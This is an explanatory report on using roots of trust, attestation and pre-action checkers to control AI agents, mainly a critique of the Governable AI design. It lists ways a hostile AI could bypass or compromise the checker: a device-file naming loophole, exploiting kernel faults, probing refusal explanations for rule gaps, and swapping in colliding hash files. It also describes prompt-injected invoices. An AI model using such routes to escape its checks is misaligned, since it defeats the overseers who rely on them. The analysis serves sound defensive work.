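# Root-of-trust designs for verifying the actions and outputs of AI systems

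## What is a root of trust, and what could it check in an AI system?

A root of trust is a component of a computer system that people trust without further proof and use as the basis for trusting everything built on it. It is usually a small piece of hardware, such as a security chip, or a closely guarded cryptographic key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *roots of trust* defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." Designers often put the root of trust in hardware because any program depends on the software beneath it, and a flaw in that software can defeat the program's protections. NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016) explains that malware cannot tamper with functions in hardware the way it can with functions in software.

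Engineers developed roots of trust for ordinary computers, phones and network equipment. AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses actions and other software carries them out, create a new use for them. For example, a company's purchasing agent might read an invoice for 1,800 euros and ask the payment system to pay it. Before the request reaches the bank, a checker, which is a program that decides whether a proposed action may take effect, reviews it. The company wants to know that nobody has altered the agent or the checker, that someone with authority ordered the payment, and that the payment is within the company's rules. A root of trust can help with each of these in different ways and to different degrees.

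### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function computes it by turning a file of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. If someone changes the invoice from 1,800 to 7,800 euros, its hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who holds the correct hash can therefore check whether a copy of the file has been altered, wherever the copy came from.

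Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not whether their contents are any good. An AI model's weights, the numbers it has learned, are stored in files. Hashing those files can therefore establish which model a machine loaded, but not how the model will respond to a given input, such as an invoice.

A digital signature links data to a person or device through two mathematically linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To approve the invoice, the finance manager's device hashes the approval and combines the hash with her private key to produce the signature. The payment system can then use the public key to check that her private key made the signature and that nobody has changed the approval since. The check shows only that someone used the key, so a signature made by a thief with a copy of it would also pass.

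The payment system must also confirm that the public key belongs to the finance manager. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. A certificate authority, an organisation that issues such statements, signs it with its own key, which may also have a certificate. The chain of certificates ends at a root certificate already stored in the payment system, which the system accepts without any further signature.

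### Secure boot and measured boot

When a computer starts, it has to establish trust in its software piece by piece, because any program that checks the others needs checking too. It usually does this through a chain of trust, in which each component verifies the next before relying on it. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the process for machines that follow UEFI, the common standard for the firmware built into PCs and servers. The firmware initialises the hardware and switches on its checking mechanism. It then starts the drivers for storage, graphics and networking, chooses a disk to start from, and checks the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader usually checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, before handing over control. Some kernels go on to check drivers and services, and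 applications, including any AI agent, come last.

Secure boot is the version of this process that blocks unapproved software. The firmware checks each boot program against a deny list and then an allow list, both made up of certificates and hashes. It runs the program only if it matches the allow list and does not match the deny list. An unsigned program can still run if its hash is on the allow list. To prevent an intruder from adding entries, the firmware rejects any change to the lists that is not signed with one of a further set of keys it already trusts.

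Having secure boot on does not guarantee that every program was checked at startup, or that every program passed. According to the NSA, firmware set for a fast start may skip checking programs that it uses often or that have not changed. The machine may also start without a blocked program if that program was not essential.

Measured boot records what software a machine loads but doesn't block any of it. Each measurement is a hash of a piece of software, recorded when that software is loaded. According to *Measured Boot*, documentation from the open-source firmware project coreboot, an initial component takes the first measurement before the measured code gets control, and each later component does the same for the next. The hashes go to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and records measurements during start-up.

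The TPM keeps the measurements in registers, and the way it updates them is what makes the record useful. Until the machine restarts, software cannot set a start-up register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it:

new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

The final value depends on every measurement and their order. Malicious software that loads late can add an entry, but it cannot remove the entries made before it ran, including the one that recorded its own loading. According to a developer's blog post, *Measured Boot and Event Log across TF-A / OP-TEE / U-Boot / Linux* (raymo200915, 2024), register 0 covers the firmware root of trust, register 4 the bootloader, and register 7 the secure boot keys and policy.

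A register holds a single hash, and nobody can tell from it what the machine loaded, so the computer also keeps an event log in ordinary memory with a readable description of each measurement. These logs can be long and detailed. *PCR Boot Events*, from the open-source networking project strongSwan, reproduces the log of one Ubuntu machine, with 136 entries that went into TPM registers. GNU GRUB, a bootloader common on Linux machines, records every command it executes and every file it loads. U-Boot's *Measured Boot* describes a bootloader that measures both the Linux image and the settings it passes to Linux. Measuring the settings is sensible because they can switch off an approved kernel's protections.

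An intruder could edit a log in ordinary memory, so an inspector checks it by replaying it, which means running the listed hashes through the formula above and comparing the result with the register. Intel's attestation service returns an error if the two don't match, according to its documentation. Once the replay matches, the inspector can trust the individual entries and test the relevant ones against a policy, such as a requirement that secure boot was on. This is more practical than requiring one exact register value, which changes with every harmless update.

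Secure boot and TPM-based reporting work independently. The NSA warns that some administrators wrongly assume secure boot is active because they use the TPM to report on the machine.

### Remote attestation

The payment system in the invoice example probably runs on a different machine from the agent, perhaps at a bank. It cannot look into the agent's TPM. Remote attestation gives it a hardware-signed statement of which software the agent's machine is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the general scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards of the internet. They distinguish the attester, which produces evidence about itself, the verifier, which assesses the evidence, and the relying party, which acts on the result. One common arrangement would work as follows for the invoice:

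1. The verifier sends the agent's machine a nonce, an unpredictable number it has not used before.
2. The machine returns its register values and the nonce, signed with a key held in the TPM, together with the event log.
3. The verifier checks the signature, replays the log and compares the entries with reference values, the hashes of software known to be good.
4. The verifier signs a result and sends it to the payment system, which treats the machine as non-compliant until a satisfactory result arrives.

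The nonce prevents an intruder from resending last month's good report, but it doesn't guarantee that the values in a new report are recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may have recorded the values long before it signed them, and that its state may change immediately after signing. If the purchasing agent's machine started three weeks ago, a report signed this morning may still describe the software as it was then.

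A TPM also relies on other components to hash the software, because it does not inspect software itself. If a compromised component sends it a false hash, the TPM will store and sign it, so the signed statement is only as reliable as the code that took the measurements.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a machine that the processor protects so that the operator should be unable to read or alter its code and data, although researchers have broken this protection. A company could put only the checker and its signing key in a TEE and leave the rest of the machine outside. Birkholz and colleagues place TEEs in the middle of their scale of protection, above an operating system's ordinary separation of programs and below specialised hardware that resists physical attacks on the chip.

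One use case already involves machine learning. A manufacturer ships a device with an encrypted model on it and releases the decryption key only after a protected environment in the device has passed attestation. This is meant to stop customers and attackers from copying the model. The attestation checks the device, not the quality of the model's outputs. Governable AI, a research proposal, would extend a chain of trust from a security chip to the commands an AI issues.

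### The trusted computing base and the reference monitor

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the guarantee. For the purchasing agent, it includes the security chip, the processor, the firmware, the bootloader, the kernel, the checker, the file that holds the payment rules, and the program that sends the order to the bank. A fault in any of these could let a forbidden payment through.

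Whether the AI model belongs on that list depends on the design. If every payment must pass the checker and the model has no other way to reach the bank, a faulty model can make a bad request but cannot turn a forbidden request into a payment. The main attraction of such designs is that the company can enforce a payment limit without completely understanding a very large model, and can concentrate on the checker, which is a much smaller program.

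The idea goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write a program to take over the machine. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be laid out as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and the permitted operations in the cells.

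Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements this idea:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

If someone can alter the security mechanism, its decisions can't be trusted. If some programs can bypass it, they become part of the mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Certifying that the mechanism works requires analysing it completely.

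The panel applied these requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write data on other devices, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

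A checker for the purchasing agent could fail each of these requirements. If the agent also has a company credit card number, it can make payments without invoking the checker. If the agent can edit the file with the payment rules, the checker is not tamper-proof. If the checker is a large language model, nobody can analyse it completely. Testing does not make up for this last weakness. Anderson observed that when a team of testers fails to break into a system, the only justified conclusion is that its security is unknown. If a company sends its agent a thousand fraudulent invoices and the agent rejects them all, the company still cannot be sure that it would reject others.

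### Three questions about one payment

Suppose the company has a rule that the agent may pay invoices of up to 2,000 euros if the supplier is on the company's register and the invoice matches an open purchase order. The request to pay 1,800 euros then raises three separate questions.

Measured boot and remote attestation check whether the approved software is running by comparing hashes of the agent and the checker with those of the approved versions.

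Who authorised the payment? A signature and a certificate address this, by linking the request to the finance manager's key.

Is this payment allowed? The checker addresses this, by comparing the amount, the supplier and the purchase order with the rule.

A good answer to one of these questions should not reassure us about the others. Suppose a fraudster emails an agent a convincing invoice containing text designed to mislead it. The agent's machine correctly passes attestation, because every program on it is approved. The start-up measurements don't cover the invoice, which arrived later as data. The approved software then requests a payment to the fraudster that nobody authorised.

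Suppose the finance manager did sign, but overlooked that the company had already paid this invoice last week and closed the purchase order. Her signature is valid and she has the authority to give it, but the payment still breaks the rule. Checking her signature also doesn't show whether an intruder has altered the agent that presents it.

Or suppose the supplier is on the register, the order is open and 1,800 euros is under the limit, so the payment satisfies the rule. The request may still have come from an employee who had no authority to make it and used a colleague's access to the agent. The company should probably add a requirement for a valid signature to its rule, but the checker would then need evidence about the signature as well as the invoice.

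Older work on computer security also separated identification from other checks. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain make, so proof that a device is in good condition is not enough for access. Anderson stated that the reference monitor depends on positive identification of every user, but left the means of identification outside the concept. If identification fails, a monitor can correctly apply the finance manager's permissions to the wrong person.

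### Gates and signed records

A gate is the point through which every action must pass and where the checker's decision is enforced. For the invoice, the payment order either goes through the gate to the bank or stops there. A signed record, by contrast, lets an auditor later establish what happened and detect any alteration. It might contain the hash of the invoice, the identity of the software, the finance manager's approval and the checker's decision. If the 1,800 euros has gone to a fraudster, the record may help the company find the error and assign responsibility, but it does not recover the money.

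Secure boot is a gate in this sense, and measured boot produces a record. A record can also be used as a gate if someone withholds something until the record passes inspection. Birkholz and colleagues mention a bank system that refuses to transact with a machine not known to be in a good state. Similarly, the payment system could refuse requests from the purchasing agent until it has a recent attestation result. This works as a gate only if the inspection comes before the payment. A company that collects signed reports but reads them only at the end of the quarter has records but no gate, however strong the signatures are.

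Unlike a record, a gate has to complete its check while the supplier is waiting, and a mistaken refusal holds up a legitimate payment. A record may be enough for actions that the company can easily undo, such as saving a draft order. A bank transfer is a better candidate for a gate.

### The assumption at the end of the chain

Every chain of trust ends in an assumption. The company trusts the checker because a sound kernel loaded it, the kernel because of the bootloader, and the bootloader because of the firmware. In coreboot, the first block of code measures itself, so the chain begins with software that nothing earlier has checked. Intel and AMD have since added mechanisms in which the processor validates a piece of the manufacturer's code, which then validates the first block. This improves security because a processor is harder for an intruder to alter than a program, but the company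 now has to rely on Intel or AMD.

Birkholz and colleagues define roots of trust similarly, as components that in most cases produce no evidence about themselves, so someone else, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for them. The manufacturer's own procedures have the same problem. A factory that installs secret keys in its chips needs other keys to protect them in transit, and those keys needed protection when the factory first installed them. At some factories, locked doors and limited access protect the first keys in this sequence.

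The paper therefore separates trust, a choice one party makes about another, from trustworthiness, a quality of the other party. Attestation provides evidence of trustworthiness for the components above the root. The company has to decide whether to trust the root itself based on the manufacturer's reputation, outside tests of the chip or its own inspection.

The verifier has some control over which devices it trusts. It can trust a manufacturer's key, and with it every device that the manufacturer vouches for, or it can store the keys of the company's own machines and accept no others. The second option excludes a device of the same make held by a stranger, who would have unlimited time to attack the hardware, but someone has to check each machine before adding its key and keep the list up to date.

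## How would a chain of trust from a security chip to an AI's commands work?

Governable AI is a design in which a security chip anchors a checker that reviews every command an AI gives to a machine. Wang and colleagues, who published it in August 2025, wanted a safeguard that would hold even against an AI far more intelligent than people and determined to escape their control, so the design doesn't depend on the AI having good goals. Their worked example is a self-driving car. They listed the ways to attack the design, wrote a proof that it is secure and built a prototype, so readers can trace what the claimed guarantee depends on.

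### The controller and its checker

The AI plans the driving on one computer. A separate computer, the controller, operates the actuators, the devices that turn the wheels and apply the brakes. To steer or brake, the AI sends a command to the controller, where the rule enforcement module checks it against a set of rules and the current state of the car. The state includes sensor readings and values calculated from them, such as speed.

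The checker can approve, correct or reject a command. Suppose a rule limits the steering angle to 5 degrees at 100 kilometres an hour, and the AI outputs a command for 30 degrees. The checker reduces the angle to 5 degrees and sends the corrected command to the steering. If the checker rejects a command, it substitutes a "no operation" command, so it sends nothing to the actuators.

The checker consists of an interpreter, a rule engine and the rules. Transport specialists might write the rules in a restricted language close to ordinary English, and a traffic authority might approve them. The interpreter translates them into a formal version, which the rule engine applies to each command. Because the rules are in a separate file, the authority can change a limit without asking a programmer to change the checker's code. But the interpreter is then part of the trusted computing base, because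 a rule it mistranslates would still have a valid signature.

Wang and colleagues restrict the rules to make the checker easier to analyse. A rule can't refer back to itself or involve probabilities, and the checker's inputs can take only a limited range of values. The same command in the same state always gets the same decision. Engineers could therefore use tools such as CBMC and KLEE, which search a program's possible executions for errors. They could also write a proof that the code is correct and verify it with a proof checker such as Coq or Isabelle, although proof checkers can have bugs too. The restrictions serve the same purpose as Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to analyse completely.

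The controller has a TPM, and start-up checks are meant to ensure that the controller runs the approved operating system. The operating system verifies the checker's signature before loading it. It also acts as the gate by letting only the checker open the ports that lead to the sensors and actuators. The chain of trust runs from the chip to the operating system, the checker, the rules, and finally the command that reaches the brakes.

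### Signing and loading a rule

The rules and the checker each need a signature, and the design has a separate signing terminal for each. The terminals stay offline and can remain switched off between uses. Each has its own TPM and protected operating system. Signers carry USB keys, each with a chip that generates and stores a private key. The chip can export its public key and the signatures it makes, but not the private key.

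If an official at the traffic authority wanted to approve a new steering limit, the process would go as follows:

1. She plugs her USB key into the rule-signing terminal and asks its signing program to sign the rules file.
2. The program computes the file's hash and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip signs the hash with the private key and returns the signature.
4. Someone copies the file and the signature to the car's controller. The connection doesn't have to be secure, because the controller will detect any change.
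5. The checker computes the hash of the file it received and verifies the signature with the authority's public key, which is built into the checker.
6. If the signature is valid and the version number is right, the checker loads the rules. The version number presumably prevents someone from reinstalling an old rules file whose signature is still valid.

The chip receives only a hash, so it cannot check which file it is signing. If an intruder altered the signing program, the official could read one rule on the screen and sign another, even though her private key never left the chip. The terminal therefore needs as much protection as the key.

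The key that signs the checker is also more powerful than the key that signs rules. The checker contains the authority's public key, so anyone who can sign a new checker can replace that public key and make the car accept rules from somebody else.

To reduce dependence on one person, Wang and colleagues suggest that the rules could require signatures from M of N authorised people, such as three out of five. A thief would then need to obtain three USB keys. This would help much less if all the signers used the same compromised terminal, because its signing program could show each of them the same false text.

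These signatures approve a rule once, and the checker then applies it to every command. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) instead proposes that before each consequential action, several parties attest that its real-world preconditions hold. For an invoice, the warehouse might attest that the goods had arrived, and the finance department that the bill was still unpaid. This could catch problems that no general rule covers, but collecting several signatures would take too long for urgent actions such as braking a car.

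*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentBound, another framework with signed rules, in which the owner of an AI agent signs each version. As well as gating the agent's actions, AgentBound produces signed receipts that people can use to verify its decisions later.

### Three assumptions

Wang and colleagues state three assumptions, which they label H1, H2 and H3:

- H1: The AI and the critical application run on physically separate devices.
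- H2: Attackers use only software, including attacks over a network, and do not tamper with the hardware.
- H3: People can write rules that cover known and foreseeable risks.

H1 keeps the AI off the controller, but the two computers still have to exchange commands. A fault in the program that receives those commands could give the AI access to the controller.

The paper's example of what H2 excludes is a robot that solders the car's control circuits to the AI's output. H2 would also seem to exclude a mechanic whom the AI had persuaded or paid to do the same. This is a large exclusion for a design meant to contain a superhuman AI, especially for cars, which spend much of their time within reach of owners, garages and thieves.

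H3 is an assumption about people and the world. Wang and colleagues say they consider the completeness of the rules a governance matter, outside the technical problem they set out to solve.

### The nine attack paths

The designers consider an AI that makes mistakes, one that outsiders manipulate, and one that attacks the system itself. The first two could cause harm through faults in the checker's code or in the rules. An AI that attacks the system could also cause harm in seven other ways.

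| Attack path | Proposed defence | What the defence needs |
|---|---|---|
| The checker's code has a fault | Short code, exhaustive testing and formal verification | Flawless checker code |
| The rules are wrong or incomplete | Experts and public bodies write them | Adequate rules |
| The AI bypasses the checker | The operating system blocks access to the actuators | An intact platform |
| The AI compromises the checker | The platform verifies the checker's signature before loading it | An intact platform and an unleaked key |
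| The AI compromises the operating system | The TPM and start-up checks protect it | An intact platform |
| The AI compromises the trusted computing platform | The platform protects itself against software attacks | An intact platform |
| The AI compromises the signing program | The terminal verifies the program before loading it | An intact platform in the terminal |
| The AI alters the rules file | The checker verifies the file's signature | An intact checker and signing program, and an unleaked key |
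| The private key leaks | The chip does not export it | No physical attack on the chip |

The paper reduces nine paths to a few by showing that many of them depend on others. To reach the brakes directly, the AI would first have to compromise the controller's operating system. To run an altered checker, it would have to defeat the platform that verifies the signature. To install altered rules, it would have to compromise the checker or the signing program, or obtain the key. The remaining requirements are flawless checker code, adequate rules, an intact platform and a key that has not leaked.

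This work is useful because it helps engineers decide where to concentrate, but its argument that the platform remains intact is very short. Wang and colleagues state that, without physical attacks, the platform can protect itself and the software that runs on it. But start-up checks cover only the loading of the operating system, so they would not reveal an AI that later exploited a fault in that system.

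The prototype uses Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of source code, although any one machine runs only part of it. Anderson's panel had already judged a much smaller operating system too large to analyse completely. The checker may be small, but no one has proved that the operating system beneath it is free of faults. Wang and colleagues list a formal analysis of all the modules the checker depends on as future work.

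They also suggest building the checker from existing rule engines, such as Drools, which runs on Java, or CLIPS, which NASA developed. They note that these engines have long been used in demanding settings. Long use is evidence of reliability, but much weaker evidence than the exhaustive verification they propose elsewhere in the paper. A general-purpose engine and its supporting software are also much harder to verify than a short list of comparisons.

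The list of paths has gaps too. It doesn't include false sensor readings, although the checker relies on the car's measured state. If dirt on a camera hides an obstacle, a correct checker with correct rules could approve a command to accelerate. The list covers the leak of a private key, but not an official who is deceived or bribed into signing a harmful rule.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes more cautious claims about a similar design. It offers no unconditional guarantee if an attacker compromises the gate or the root of the signing system. It also recommends that designers state whether their attacker can compromise the kernel, a privileged operator or an outside service. Wang and colleagues call their mechanism unbreakable under their assumptions, but one of those assumptions, H2, still allows software attacks on the kernel. Their claim that those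 attacks will fail needs the most support.

### The experiments

The main experiment tested whether the checker could keep a route planner within the rules. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to plan routes on grid maps where some squares were impassable. They generated ten random maps of each size. When the model ran without the checker, a route counted as a failure if it broke the rules. When the checker was on, it rejected any move onto an impassable square and returned an explanation, and the model tried again until it proposed a permitted move.

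| Map size | Success of the model alone | Success with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5×5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7×7 | 10% | 100% |

The experiment shows that a checker can stop a planner from ever breaking a simple rule that it otherwise breaks often. This result was almost certain in advance, because the checker had a correct rule about impassable squares and refused every move that broke it.

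A checker that only refuses moves can't find a route, so the improvement in reaching the destination probably came from the extra attempts and the explanations, which the model working alone did not get. On a small map with a route to the destination, a program that picked moves at random and tried again after each refusal would also arrive eventually. A fairer comparison would have given the model the same number of attempts and some feedback in both conditions.

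The samples are also small. The description of the tests could mean either 10 or 100 runs for each map size. With 10 runs, a system with a true success rate of 75 percent would get a perfect score about 6 percent of the time.

The model is also old. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, and newer models may well need less help on a 7×7 map. The more serious limit for the design is that the model made mistakes but didn't try to attack the checker. A hostile planner could use the checker's explanations for its refusals to search for gaps in the rules.

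The tampering tests concerned the files on the controller's disk. Wang and colleagues signed the checker with a private key in a hardware chip, using the common tool OpenSSL. They then set the Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which can check files before the kernel opens or runs them, to refuse any file without a valid signature. Linux refused to run the altered checker or open the altered rules file, and it logged the reason each time.

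For the bypass test, they added a small program to the kernel that intercepts attempts to open the actuator's device file. It returns an error unless the requesting process has the checker's process number. A process named "malicious_ai" tried to open the file and failed. This process ran on the controller itself, so the test went beyond H1, under which the AI would be on another device.

Wang and colleagues state that the block applies even to a program with administrator rights. But their published code identifies the actuator by the name of its device file, while Linux identifies a device by a number. An administrator could probably create a second device file for the same actuator under another name, and the code would let any program open that file. This fault is easy to fix, but the test could not have found it because the malicious process tried only the expected name.

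These tests show that engineers can assemble the design from existing parts, and that the parts stop the simplest attacks. They provide little evidence about whether the design would stop a capable attacker, because nobody tried to exploit the kernel, corrupt the checker's memory while it was running, or trick a signer.

### The proof

The formal proof aims to show that whatever command the AI sends, the command that comes out of the checker is acceptable. Wang and colleagues write rectify(c, r, s) for the result of applying rule r to command c when the car is in state s. They start from eight premises, which in words are roughly these:

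- There is a rule q such that rectify(c, q, s) is an acceptable command for every c and every s. This is the formal version of H3.
- Each public key has exactly one matching private key.
- Verifying a signature on some data returns the original data exactly when the two keys match.
- Two files have the same hash only if they are the same file.
- The approved checker, given c, r and s, outputs rectify(c, r, s).
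- The signing program signs the hash of the file it receives.
- When the controller loads a checker, it verifies the signature on the approved checker and finds that the result equals the hash of the loaded one.
- When the checker loads a rule, it does the same with the signature on q.

The proof then has nine steps:

1. If verifying a signature on one file gives the hash of another, the two files are identical and the keys match.
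2. The loaded checker is therefore identical to the approved checker.
3. The key that signed it was the proper key for signing checkers.
4. The loaded rule is identical to q.
5. The key that signed it was the proper key for signing rules.
6. The approved checker, applied to q, outputs rectify(c, q, s).
7. The loaded checker does so too, since it is the same program.
8. With the loaded rule, it still outputs rectify(c, q, s), since that rule is q.
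9. By H3, this output is acceptable.

The conclusion follows mostly from H3 and the premise that the checker is correct. If a trustworthy mechanic installed the right checker and rules by hand on a controller with no signatures, the checker would still output rectify(c, q, s) because it is correct, and that output would be acceptable by H3. The cryptographic steps establish only that the loaded files are the ones people approved.

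H3 also requires only that a good rule exist. The premise about loading then requires that the authority signed that same rule. If an authority signed a bad rule by mistake, the proof would not apply to its cars, even if a good rule existed.

The premises about loading have a similar problem. They cover only a signature on the approved checker, but an attacker would present something else, such as a forged signature on a harmful checker. To rule this out, the proof needs a premise that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. Wang and colleagues mention this property, called unforgeability, when they discuss signing algorithms, but they leave it out of the proof. Without it, step 1 does not follow from the premises they cite, because those premises allow verification with an unmatched key to return the hash of a different file.

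The premise about hashes is not literally true, because there are infinitely many possible files and only 2^256 possible SHA-256 hashes, so some files must share a hash. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a tiny chance of such a collision and set it aside. The usual claim is that no attacker with realistic computing power can find one. The difficulty of finding collisions matters if an AI helps draft the rules, because it could try to prepare a harmless and a harmful version with the same hash, have the authority sign the harmless one, and then replace it with the harmful one.

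They go too far when they write that modern cryptography would withstand an adversary with infinite intelligence. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find a collision by trial and error, and a highly intelligent one might find a shortcut. SHA-1 was a standard hash function for years before researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI used such a shortcut to produce two files with the same hash in 2017. A more accurate conclusion is that an attacker can't make the controller load an altered file without breaking a cryptographic method that experts currently believe to be secure.

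Even with a perfect hash function, the proof covers only what the controller loads. Step 7 moves from two identical files to the claim that the running program behaves as intended. That claim holds only if the processor and operating system execute the file faithfully for as long as the car is moving. If the AI sends a malformed command that corrupts the checker's memory, the file on disk still has a valid signature, but the running program does something else. The proof therefore assumes an intact platform twice, once when the platform verifies the files and again when it runs them.

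The proof also doesn't cover the gate. Its conclusion is about the checker's output, and the actuators don't appear in any of its premises or steps. If the AI had a second connection to the brakes, the car could crash even if every line of the proof were true. Wang and colleagues argue separately that the operating system prevents such a connection, but they have not proved it.

Several formulas contain errors. The premise about keys uses "if and only if" where it should use "if", and taken literally it implies that every private key matches every public key. The formula for loading a rule has the hash of q on both sides, so it omits the rule that the checker loaded, and step 4 doesn't follow from it. Step 9 equates a single command with the whole set of acceptable commands. These errors are easy to correct and don't show that the design is insecure. But a proof checker such as Coq would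 have rejected steps 4 and 9 as printed, so Wang and colleagues probably didn't use one to check this proof.

### Can people write adequate rules?

The paper uses two versions of H3. Its wording describes H3 as concerning rules for known and foreseeable risks, but the formula in the proof covers every command in every state, including states that nobody foresaw. The proof needs this stronger version, while the paper argues only for the weaker one, with examples such as slowing down for obstacles and keeping a safe distance from other cars when changing lanes.

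The stronger version is easy to satisfy for a parked car, because rejecting every command keeps the car where it is, which is acceptable but useless. Rejecting a command may be dangerous when the car is moving. The checker then sends nothing to the actuators, so a car approaching a bend might go straight on. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that blindly stopping a vehicle or a medical device can also create a hazard. It therefore allows for a reduced mode of operation that designers have verified in advance, such as slowing down and pulling over.

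The AI could also do harm by sending no command. Wang and colleagues treat a missing command as a "no operation" command in their formulas, so a rule could in principle replace it with a braking command. But in the implementation they describe, the checker acts when it receives a command. A real car would need a timer that starts the check when the AI has sent nothing for too long.

Some states may have no acceptable command. If a child runs into the road two metres in front of a fast car, every command may lead to a collision. H3 is then false for that state, unless "acceptable" means the least harmful option. That definition would be reasonable, but a rule for finding the least harmful option is much harder to write than one that limits the steering angle.

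Rules that are sensible separately may also conflict. The limit on sharp turns at high speed prevents the car from rolling over, but it could also stop the AI from swerving around an obstacle when it is too late to brake. Rule writers would have to decide which risk is greater at each speed and distance. The tools that Wang and colleagues recommend can find a case the rules don't cover, or two rules that conflict, but people still have to decide what the car should do in that case.

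*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends checking the policy again when an action takes effect, because circumstances may have changed since the first check. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the effect of a step can also depend on the steps before it. For example, an agent that reads a confidential file and then sends an email may leak information, even if each step is permitted on its own. In Governable AI, the decision function keeps no memory of its own, so a rule about such a sequence would work only if the designers included the relevant history in the state. Including more history makes the checker harder to test exhaustively.

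H3 is even more demanding when the AI's commands are programs. A steering command is a number within a limited range, but a coding agent may submit a program that does almost anything. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether to run it, and must support every approval with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The paper proves that no such gatekeeper can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

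The proof uses a program that searches for a solution to a puzzle and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one, so the program is safe exactly when no solution exists. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program of this kind could also certify every computation that never ends as endless. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that this is impossible.

One of Pérez-Acle's example programs searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. The program passed all the tests, which ran for up to a million steps, but no one can currently certify that it is safe.

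A time limit makes every program checkable in principle. But a checker that is always correct must, for some programs, take about as long as the limit. A longer rulebook doesn't remove the problem, because any sound rulebook leaves out some safe program of roughly its own length. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficult cases were atypical and that an adversary would have to construct them. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for Governable AI, which is meant to withstand an AI that looks for such cases.

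The theorem does not refute H3, which requires only that everything the checker lets through is acceptable. A checker can meet that requirement by refusing any program it can't certify, though it will then refuse some safe ones too. Pérez-Acle suggests a similar solution, in which the gatekeeper uses a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. Someone then has to decide which programs are important enough to be on the list.

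A commenter on *in response to critiques of guaranteed safe ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is much more pessimistic. Guaranteed safe AI is a research approach that seeks rigorous guarantees about what AI systems will do. The commenter complains that its supporters rely on well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but on current and near-future AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. The commenter also dismisses the idea that people will be able to specify and verify nontrivial safety properties.

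The comment was not about Governable AI, and its last claim seems too strong for something like a steering limit, which people can state and verify. But its complaint about domains applies fairly well. Wang and colleagues justify their design by the danger of a superintelligent AI, but the rule in their experiment bars a planner from entering certain squares on a map. A rule against manipulating voters or helping someone build a weapon would have to define those acts using a limited set of inputs, and the paper gives no example of this.

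## How does a checker apply rules to an action before it takes effect?

An AI agent that works with ordinary software acts through tool calls. The model names a function and its arguments, such as a payment function with a supplier, an amount and an invoice number, and other software runs the function. The purchasing agent needs a checker between the model and the payment function, much as Governable AI puts one between a computer and a car's brakes. Several groups published designs for such checkers in 2026, and most of the designs process a request in similar steps.

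### One request, from the model to the bank

Suppose the agent asks to pay the invoice for 1,800 euros. The gate has to intercept this call, so the company connects the agent to the gate instead of the payment function. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) did this in *Authenticated Workflows* for nine common agent frameworks and interfaces, using adapters of 200 to 500 lines of code. The adapter diverts each call to the gate, and developers use the framework as before.

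The checker then normalises the request, or puts it into a standard form, because two programs can read the same text differently. A German supplier may write 7,800 euros as "7.800". A checker that reads this as seven euros and eighty cents would treat it as below the 2,000-euro limit, but a bank that reads it the German way would pay 7,800. The gate should therefore send the bank the standard form that it checked and discard the original text.

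Computer commands are harder to normalise, because an attacker can spell a forbidden command with escape codes or assemble it from variables. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a checker for agents' commands and other tool calls that undoes nine kinds of disguise before applying its rules. In tests of an earlier version, this step alone halved the share of disguised attacks that the checker missed.

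Next, the checker applies the rule to the current facts. For the invoice, it looks up the supplier in the register and confirms that the purchase order is open. It should take these facts from the company's own records, because a manipulated agent could falsely claim that the order is open. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) puts the request, the relevant facts and the version of the rules into one structured file, so an auditor can later see why the system approved the action.

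The checker then allows the request, blocks it or asks a person to decide. For example, it might send an invoice for 2,300 euros from a well-known supplier to the finance manager. Yang adds a "warn" verdict, which lets the action go ahead but sends a caution to an operator or a log. Asking a person stops the action, but He and Yu point out that constant human approval becomes a bottleneck when agents act on a large scale.

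If the verdict is to allow the payment, a separate program sends the order to the bank, using credentials that the agent never holds.

### Keeping the credentials away from the agent

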